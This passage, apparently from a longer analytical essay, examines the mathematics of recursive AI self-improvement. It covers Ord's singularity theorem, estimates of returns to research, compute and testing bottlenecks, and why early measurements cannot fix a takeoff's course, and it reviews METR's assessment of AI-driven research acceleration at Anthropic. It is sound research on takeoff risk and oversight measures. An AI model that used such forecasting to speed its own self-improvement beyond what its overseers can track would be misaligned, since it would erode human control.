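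In Ord's mathematics, a singularity depends almost entirely on how quickly the rounds of self-improvement follow one another, and little on the size of the gains. It isn't enough for the time per round to approach zero. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity however large the gains. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

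Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions because infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. In the growth equation, λ is 1 and β is 0, which gives p = 2. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed-ups need not be exponential.

If no round can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months altogether, and leave the computers 32 times as fast. The sixth would take about three weeks without the limit, but it and every later doubling take a month. Speed then grows exponentially and there is no singularity. But it still multiplies by 4,096 every year, so a year after the limit takes effect the computers are about 131,000 times as fast as at the start.

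This example shows why Ord's theorem is not very reassuring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as capability going to infinity in finite time. The theorem makes such an explosion very unlikely, because engineers cannot shorten training runs and experiments indefinitely. But if the term means years of progress in months or less, an explosion is still entirely possible. Ord agrees that even a steady tenfold speed-up, a decade of progress every year, could be dangerous.

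### Estimates of the returns to research

When AI efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, their growth rates can be used to estimate the returns to research. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI models on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the decline in computing power that models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of effort.

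Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for other parts of AI:

| Field | Returns to research | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
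| Running AI models on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The data behind these numbers are also fairly crude. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This count is misleading if neighbouring fields contributed ideas and grew at a different rate. Computing power was also growing quickly during the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the returns look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the returns look too low.

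Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, using Ho and Whitfill's results, which have central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent progress in training. After about 8.5 doublings, or roughly a year and a half, AI would improve ten times as fast as it does today. They assume that computing power stays fixed and that neither experiments nor data slow the research.

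This figure is less certain than the estimates of returns used to calculate it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, as if researchers helped one another more than they hindered one another, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. Historical growth rates mainly constrain the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on their difference. If both were half as large, returns to research would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

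Returns only slightly above 1 would accelerate progress very slowly. With Tadepalli's 1.07 and a β of 1, each doubling takes 95% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster only after about 47 doublings. By then, efficiency would have risen more than a hundred-trillion-fold, probably far beyond what is physically possible. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the same speedup requires only about a 360-fold rise. Showing that an explosion is likely therefore requires showing that returns are well above 1, and the estimates in the table are not good enough for that.

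Tadepalli's main contribution is to separate efficiency from capability, which in this model is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If efficiency improves but capability stalls, the automated tasks need almost no resources, but progress is limited by the tasks that humans still have to do. AI can do almost every task if only capability improves, but the number of AI researchers never grows. An explosion requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above that threshold, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges.

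The 49% depends on the input ranges chosen, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It is more useful as a guide to what people don't know. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

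Cunningham and colleagues looked for the threshold in another way, by asking how much each gain in model capability adds to research. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their rough figures, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. One point is about the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's engineers report a fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high, but even that would imply a gain of only about 9% per point since early 2025. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

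Cunningham and colleagues' threshold assumes that returns to research are exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the same 9% would exceed it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort. Still, the conclusion depends heavily on the returns to research, which are badly measured.

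### Loops that run through hardware and money

If computing power is fixed, all improvement has to come from software. But better AI could also help to design chips, build them and earn the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes faster than exponential if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop would be enough.

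In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Given Ord's theorem, the six years are best read as the time by which the model must have stopped being accurate. The 5% is more interesting, because it suggests that a little automation in other sectors can contribute a lot to the acceleration.

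Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three of these loops, considered alone, would sustain acceleration: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgments, but the order makes sense. Building a second chip factory requires no new ideas, so diminishing returns to ideas do not apply to it. The loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest, since factories take years to build. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review that letting machines make more machines would dramatically raise economic growth, whereas automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

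### Diminishing returns

Thorstad calls the growth assumptions implausible largely because good ideas get harder to find. In the standard evidence for this, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and drug development. If every improvement takes more effort than the last, Thorstad argued, it is strange to assume that a self-improving AI could keep growing at a constant rate, let alone a faster one.

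He is right about the trend, but it doesn't settle the matter. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, and over roughly the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of the transistor count, so returns to research were well above 1 in the field that people cite for diminishing returns. (Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so the returns to researchers alone would be lower.) Moore's law stayed merely exponential because faster chips did not produce more chip engineers, but they would add to the research workforce if AI did the research.

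Every estimate above already includes diminishing returns, in the form of β. Raising them again as a separate objection counts them twice, unless there is reason to think they will get steeper. There may be, since each idea can be found only once, and Tadepalli mentions some easy gains that AI developers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader version of the argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, since it produces the tools and knowledge that scientists use. Yet its progress looked roughly linear to him, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

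Whether progress is linear, however, depends on the choice of scale, as does Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chess programs, Ord's example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Scientific progress has no agreed unit, so Chollet's straight line might be an exponential on an equally reasonable scale. His comparison also leaves out the step that matters most in the equations, because a discovery in chemistry makes chemists more productive but does not create more of them.

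### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments. A million new researchers sharing the same machines may spend most of their time waiting to use them.

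How much a shortage of computing power limits self-improvement depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Suppose a new training method has to be tested on a model as large as the one it is meant for. A company with a fixed stock of computers can then run only a fixed number of useful tests a year. More efficient algorithms do not help, because they improve the models and the tests in the same proportion. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible in this case.

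One reply is that tests may not have to be so large. Researchers already predict how big models will behave by extrapolating from very small ones, and a large automated workforce could improve these predictions and look for methods that need fewer experiments. This is reasonable but unproven, since some ideas work only at scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains over older designs with plenty of computing power but relatively small gains with little.

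Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or computing power, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms raise capability until efficiency matches computing power, then have no further effect until computing power increases. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for why past discoveries have favoured large models: developers expected computing power to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that would use it. If so, automated researchers with a fixed stock of machines might look for and find algorithms that don't need more computing power.

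### Training time and slow tests

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If each round of improvement needs a new run, each round will take at least that long, however fast the automated researchers think. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model with shorter periods of further training, or shorten it by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability. Nobody knows the limits of either approach.

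Some loops are much shorter. An agent can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Slower loops probably determine the overall rate of self-improvement, because the quickest ones change the least.

But even with a three-month floor, progress can be fast if each round achieves a lot. A system that doubled its capability every three months would be 16 times as capable after a year, and if each round multiplied capability by more than the last, progress would be faster than exponential. The floor would keep progress at a pace people could follow only if the gains per round were also modest.

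Some improvements also need tests in the physical world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents searching for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. Even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as on a computer. The gap comes mostly from Luuk's assumption that each slow test takes a hundred times as long, but the principle is sound. Perfect judgment avoids wasted tests but doesn't shorten the necessary ones. Slow testing therefore limits new chips and medicines much more than new training code.

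### Tasks that resist automation

A common argument against expecting too much from partial automation is that the work left to people limits the speedup. If AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the project goes only ten times as fast.

Davidson and colleagues answer that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The speed limit in the example rises from 10 times to 100 times when the human share falls from 10% to 1%, so the outcome depends on how quickly that share shrinks. In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of research effort shrinks the share about 2.5-fold, which raises the upper limit on the whole research process about 11-fold. Capability alone prevented an explosion in only 7% of the simulations.

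I trust this answer less because task length is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Tadepalli infers the human share from how long tasks take skilled people, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But AI might be able to handle month-long projects and still be bad at spotting that an experiment is pointless, which may take an experienced researcher ten seconds.

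Cunningham and colleagues describe another way in which uneven automation could make progress stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half of the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process almost free would cut the total cost by only about half. They call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop accelerates and then stalls because the other process now accounts for nearly all of the cost. Spurts seem most likely where AI can check its own work easily, such as in making models run faster, and less likely in designing fundamentally new kinds of model.

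### Where growth could stop

Every model with self-sustaining growth eventually becomes wrong, because nothing physical grows for ever. The standard way to add a ceiling is to subtract a term that starts out tiny and grows faster than the rest. Exponential growth then becomes

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is far below K, the second term hardly matters and the curve looks exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel out and growth stops. Ord points out that the same correction works for faster kinds of growth. The correction could reflect a system running out of possible improvements, or becoming so large and complicated that further changes do more harm than good.

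Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might pass through several phases. Progress would start as an exponential at human speed. As AI took over the research from people, each round of improvement would get shorter, making growth faster than exponential until the handover was complete. With the rounds then as short as they could be, progress would settle into a new, much steeper exponential and finally level off.

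Ord lists several ceilings that could stop RSI below the limits of intelligence itself, which is where discussions often assume it would level off. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. It would be limited to the energy of one star for a very long time, since the others are far away. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible algorithm. A flaw in a system's original design might also stop it before it reaches any of these limits. Some ceilings are quite close. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, so it can be improved at most twofold.

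A measure of capability can even go to infinity when the system has only reached an ordinary limit. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite if the system gets every task of a certain kind right. The system might still be slow, or unable to learn anything new.

Training data could limit progress more in some subjects than in others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics, programming and, to some extent, AI research, models can generate their own problems and learn from whether their answers work. In biology the feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, than in the broad abilities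 that matter to the rest of the economy.

The ceilings matter for premise 2 only if they are close to the human level, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But the premise requires a system that far exceeds humans in general ability, and that could take much longer if some abilities improve only as fast as evidence can be gathered from the world.

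## Why early measurements cannot fix the course of a takeoff

Even if the growth equation is right and every ceiling is far away, predicting a takeoff requires a value for the feedback exponent, and small errors in that value can completely change the prediction. This sensitivity is the best support for premise 3, that nobody can tell in advance how fast or how far self-improvement will go.

### Three curves that start together

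Take the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with capability starting at 1 and k = 0.693 per year. Since 1 to any power is 1, capability starts out growing at the same rate whatever p is. If that percentage rate held, capability would double every year, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The solution is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

when p is not 1, and A(t) = e^(kt) when it is. For three exponents close together, this gives:

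- p = 0.8: A(t) = (1 + 0.1386t)^5
- p = 1.0: A(t) = 2^t
- p = 1.2: A(t) = 1/(1 − 0.1386t)^5

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1.0 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 5.07 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 8.00 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 32 | About 370 |
| 7 | 29.7 | 128 | Over 40 million |
| 7.2 | 32 | 147 | Infinite at 7.21 years |

In the last column, the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(0.2k), or 7.21 years. Yet after one year, the highest of the three figures is only 10% above the lowest.

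Measurements of AI capability are much rougher than that. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, estimates AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes half the time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom.

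Growth rates are easier to measure than levels, because an error that inflates every measurement by the same factor cancels out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

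But the estimate of the exponent, p, depends on how the doubling time changes. With p = 1.2, the first doubling takes 11.2 months and the second 9.8. With p = 0.8, they take 12.9 and 14.8 months. If each timing could be off by 10%, either pair would also be consistent with a constant doubling time.

When p is above 1, capability becomes infinite at time 1/((p − 1)k). This is 7.2 years for p = 1.2, 14.4 years for 1.1, 28.9 years for 1.05 and 144 years for 1.01. The uncertainty is much larger than the differences between these values of p. If β is 1, Tadepalli's range for the returns to research puts p between 0.45 and 2.52.

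In a more elaborate model, the same starting point can also lead to very different takeoffs. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, simulated several strengths of feedback from AI capability to AI research, keeping starting capability and underlying research productivity the same. The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence took 72 years without feedback, 53 years with the weakest feedback, and less than six months with the strongest. These results are not a forecast, because no data constrain the feedback strength and the strongest value is thirty times the weakest, but they show how much the length of the transition depends on it.

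Burtsev's model also has a threshold above which small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Growth just above the threshold at first looks like ordinary acceleration, so there is no visible break when the system crosses it. Rapid growth is not a reliable sign that it has done so, since more money and researchers alone can produce it. In one simulation, the system crosses the threshold and falls back below it well before reaching human level.

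### What a finite record leaves open

Ord calls growth singular if capability rises to infinity in a finite time. He concludes that no finite stretch of data can establish whether growth is singular, unless there are strong reasons to trust a particular equation. Suppose the record stops when capability reaches 100. Every curve that fits the record reaches 100 in a finite time, so whether growth is singular depends on what happens above 100, where there are no data.

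In the example, p could change when capability reaches 100. With p = 0.8, reaching 100 takes almost 11 years, and percentage growth falls throughout. If p then changes to 1.2 without any jump in speed, perhaps because a new kind of AI opens up fresh ideas, capability becomes infinite 18 years later. If instead p starts at 1.2, capability reaches 100 after 4.3 years. If p then drops to 1, capability doubles every 4.8 months for ever, with no singularity. In both cases, extrapolating from the first part of the curve would give the wrong long-run behaviour.

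A rising growth rate is not a reliable sign either. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow about 300-fold in a year, but would still be finite after any number of months.

Few people expect capability to become literally infinite, but the same reasoning applies to the more important question of how long it will take to get from today's systems to superintelligence. That time is the sum of the times spent at each level of capability along the way, and no system has reached those levels. Liu and colleagues also warn that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation shorter. Ord still counts returns above 1 as limited evidence that an explosion is under way.

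A famous forecast of this kind recently failed. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past human population and found that growth was accelerating. Their formula implied that the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025, and that the population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993 (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, because people were starting to have fewer children.

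The exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, which covered errors in fitting the curve but not the chance that the population would stop following it. More estimates of past population would not have helped much, but a better understanding of why people have children might have.

Forecasters of AI have the same difficulty in choosing a curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted the product of two S-shaped curves to the time horizons of 15 leading models, which METR had found to be growing exponentially. One curve represents the basic ability of language models, and the other the step-by-step reasoning that developers have trained into them since 2024. The two forecasts were similar until July 2026, after which METR's exponential kept climbing and Ge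 and colleagues' forecast levelled off. They thought it was "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November update. This is evidence against an early plateau, but growth could still level off later. If capability started at 1 and doubled every year at first, but had a ceiling of 1,000, it would reach about 31 after five years, compared with 32 under pure exponential growth. After ten years it would reach about 506, compared with 1,024.

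Ord also concludes that tiny differences near the border between kinds of growth determine what eventually happens, while the available measures of intelligence are rough and noisy. This matters because Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to research, 1.07, is very close to the border. Much cruder measurements would be enough if the exponent were far from 1. After a year, capability in the example would be 3.26 with p = 2 but only 1.76 with p = 0.3, and with p = 2 it would become infinite about five months later.

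### The same progress on different scales

Even perfect measurements would leave a choice of scale. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, playing strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent whose strength stays constant, and gains 100 points a year. Its odds of winning start even and rise to about 1.8 to 1 after one year, 3.2 to 1 after two and 10 to 1 after four. The same results show linear growth in the program's rating and exponential growth in its odds of winning.

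The feedback exponent also depends on the scale of measurement. If a new measure B is the square of A, then an exponent of 1.2 for A becomes 1.1 for B. In general, if A has exponent p and B = A^m, the exponent for B is 1 + (p − 1)/m. Two research teams could therefore study the same AI systems, make no mistakes and still report different exponents because they used different scales.

However, the date of a singularity does not change. Squaring A halves the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, but it also doubles k, so 1/((p − 1)k) stays the same. Ord shows more generally that growth that is singular on one scale is also singular on another if each scale rises without limit whenever the other does. Growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on the other, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows faster than exponentially may grow only exponentially.

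Some measures of AI do not meet Ord's condition. A time horizon, like the average time between mistakes, could become infinite while other abilities, such as creativity, lagged behind. Ord compares this to an early mathematical description of black holes, which had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary that nothing can escape. Decades later, physicists showed that this singularity came only from the choice of coordinates.

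The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 software tasks. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they allowed for this, some systems' estimated horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to stay the same for longer tasks. A future jump or stall in time horizons might therefore be due to the scale rather than a change in the systems' progress.

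Different abilities can also follow different curves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their update for METR included tasks that require judgment. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. An index weighted mostly toward coding would therefore show a different takeoff from one weighted mostly toward judgment.

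### Forecasts over a year or two

The example also has a more hopeful side. Suppose a forecaster knows today's growth rate exactly but not whether p is 0.8 or 1.2. Assuming p = 1 would give an error of at most about 5% after one year and 27% after two. A 10% error in the doubling time would matter about as much, putting capability after a year anywhere from 1.88 to 2.16. Over such a short period the current pace matters more than the exponent, and the current pace is what ErnestScribbler found to be robust. (One bias that the reanalysis could not test, stronger human testers on the harder tasks, could still change it.)

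Prediction platforms do well on precise short-term questions, but this does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). They also point out that extending a trend assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Acceleration shortens the period that a forecast can cover, so forecasts would be least useful during the fastest part of a takeoff. A forecast's reliability depends on how many doublings ahead it looks, and when p is above 1 each doubling takes less time than the last. With p = 1.2, a forecast that is reliable for a year at the start would be reliable for only about five months once capability reached 100, and three months at 1,000.

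Computing power is easier to forecast than capability, but even forecasts of computing power get much worse with time. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing power 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give a tenfold annual increase in what the report calls effective compute. If the true rate could be anywhere from 8-fold to 12-fold, the high and low forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 58 after ten. The report concludes that under exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", so an average forecast may be of little use to decision-makers.

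Physical limits narrow the range of possible takeoffs, mostly by ruling out the fastest ones. Burtsev assumes for illustration that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as human-level AI, even after improvements in software. A company that reached human-level AI with twice the computing power it needed would then have to expand that power fifty-fold. At the fourfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues give for the largest training runs, this would take 2.8 years, which would rule out Burtsev's six-month transition. But if superintelligence needed only twice as much computing power as human-level AI, the company would already have enough, and there would be no such delay. Forecasters therefore need to know where the limits are, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows when such obstacles would start to slow automated AI research.

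### Timing the rounds

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, the lengths of their rounds of self-improvement. He particularly wants to know the duration of a model's initial training and of the later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These times matter because, by his theorem, singular growth is impossible unless the rounds keep getting shorter. They also do not depend on the scale used to measure capability. A three-month training run lasts three months whether one uses Elo ratings, odds or time horizons.

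A doubling time does not show how long each round of improvement takes or how much capability it adds. Suppose two companies' systems both double in capability every six months. The first company completes a round every six months and doubles capability each time, while the second takes a year per round and quadruples it. If no round can take less than six months, the first company can accelerate only by gaining more per round, while the second could also shorten its rounds to six months.

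Burtsev also recommends measuring the length of the development cycle, because it limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. If each improvement leads to 1.5 further improvements of the same size and the cycle takes six months, the effect of an initial gain cannot double faster than about every ten months. Adding researchers and chips raises this limit only if it shortens the cycle or strengthens the feedback.

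A finite record of generation times would not determine how long later generations will take. Suppose a company's first two generations take 12 months and 6 months. If the third takes 4 months, the times may be following the pattern 12, 12/2, 12/3 and so on, whose sum is infinite, so there would be no singularity. If it takes 3 months, each generation may take half as long as the last, and infinitely many would fit into two years. This one-month difference could therefore suggest a completely different future, and neither pattern has to continue. Companies would also have to agree on which improvement loops to time, because some run inside others, and they range from rewriting an agent's software in seconds to developing new chip-making machines over decades.

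Even so, an early warning would be well worth the effort of tracking them. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI capabilities advanced quickly, and want companies to monitor how much of their AI research is automated. A share above 50%, for example, would be a reason to reconsider any forecast that assumes slow progress. With these figures and generation times, observers could tell whether AI was shortening the rounds or just doing more of the work within them.

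### Ignorance of the curve

Anyone who knows p, k and the starting capability can calculate capability at any later date. Small errors in the starting capability don't multiply as they would in a chaotic system. With p = 1.2, a 10% error in starting capability moves the whole curve by about seven weeks, but mistaking an exponent p of 1.1 for 1.2 moves the singularity by seven years.

The course of a takeoff is therefore mostly unpredictable in practice, because people do not know the values of a few parameters or the shape of the curve. Better tests, longer records and published generation times could reduce this ignorance. Premise 3 fairly describes present knowledge about the long run, but the mathematics gives no reason to think it must always be true.

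Some of the ignorance will be harder to remove. Researchers cannot measure how difficult undiscovered ideas are without trying to discover them, so they may learn how quickly returns diminish at higher levels of capability only when AI reaches those levels. In the example, the three curves differ clearly by the end of the third year, when capability is 5.69, 8 or 14.7. If the exponent is 1.2, the singularity is then just over four years away.

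## What has been measured and forecast so far

In the worked example, the three curves took about three years to separate clearly. For real AI systems, there is about one year of data from a period when AI may have been noticeably speeding up its own development, and the companies hold most of it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work between mid-August and late October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it run models free of charge. Brinsa points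 out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

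The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. A time horizon that doubled every year before October 2025 would therefore quadruple every year afterwards.

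METR's figures vary a good deal with the method:

| Models and method | Speed since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution of difficulty across the benchmark tasks, and most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well. At the bottom of that range, 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration.

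The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also makes Anthropic's 1.9 harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would presumably make the competitors' scores less reliable.

The data also fit a one-time jump followed by a steeper line. Anthropic's Mythos models, a larger family than its Opus models, scored well as soon as they appeared. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope after it was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the steeper line started ten weeks later to give researchers time to benefit from the new model. A forecaster who mistakes part of the jump for a steeper slope will overestimate future progress, because a jump adds to capability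 only once. METR thought that its newest data, from unreleased models, made a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone. dprkay agreed, and suspected that the speedup had been about 1.5 for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2.

### What caused the speedup

Human discoveries can also speed up progress. In a separate analysis of data from 2023 onwards, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Human researchers developed the step-by-step technique, so acceleration alone is not evidence of RSI.

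METR looked for other causes of the acceleration at Anthropic. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because they didn't seem worth a day or two of programming, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI.

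Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis behind the 80% figure to check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could say where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The figure deserves some weight as the judgement of well-informed and fairly independent observers.

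Anthropic's description of the speedup shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

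### Why doubling progress takes so much labour

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. At first, a 12-fold speedup for workers seems hard to reconcile with a company that is progressing twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures fit together. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

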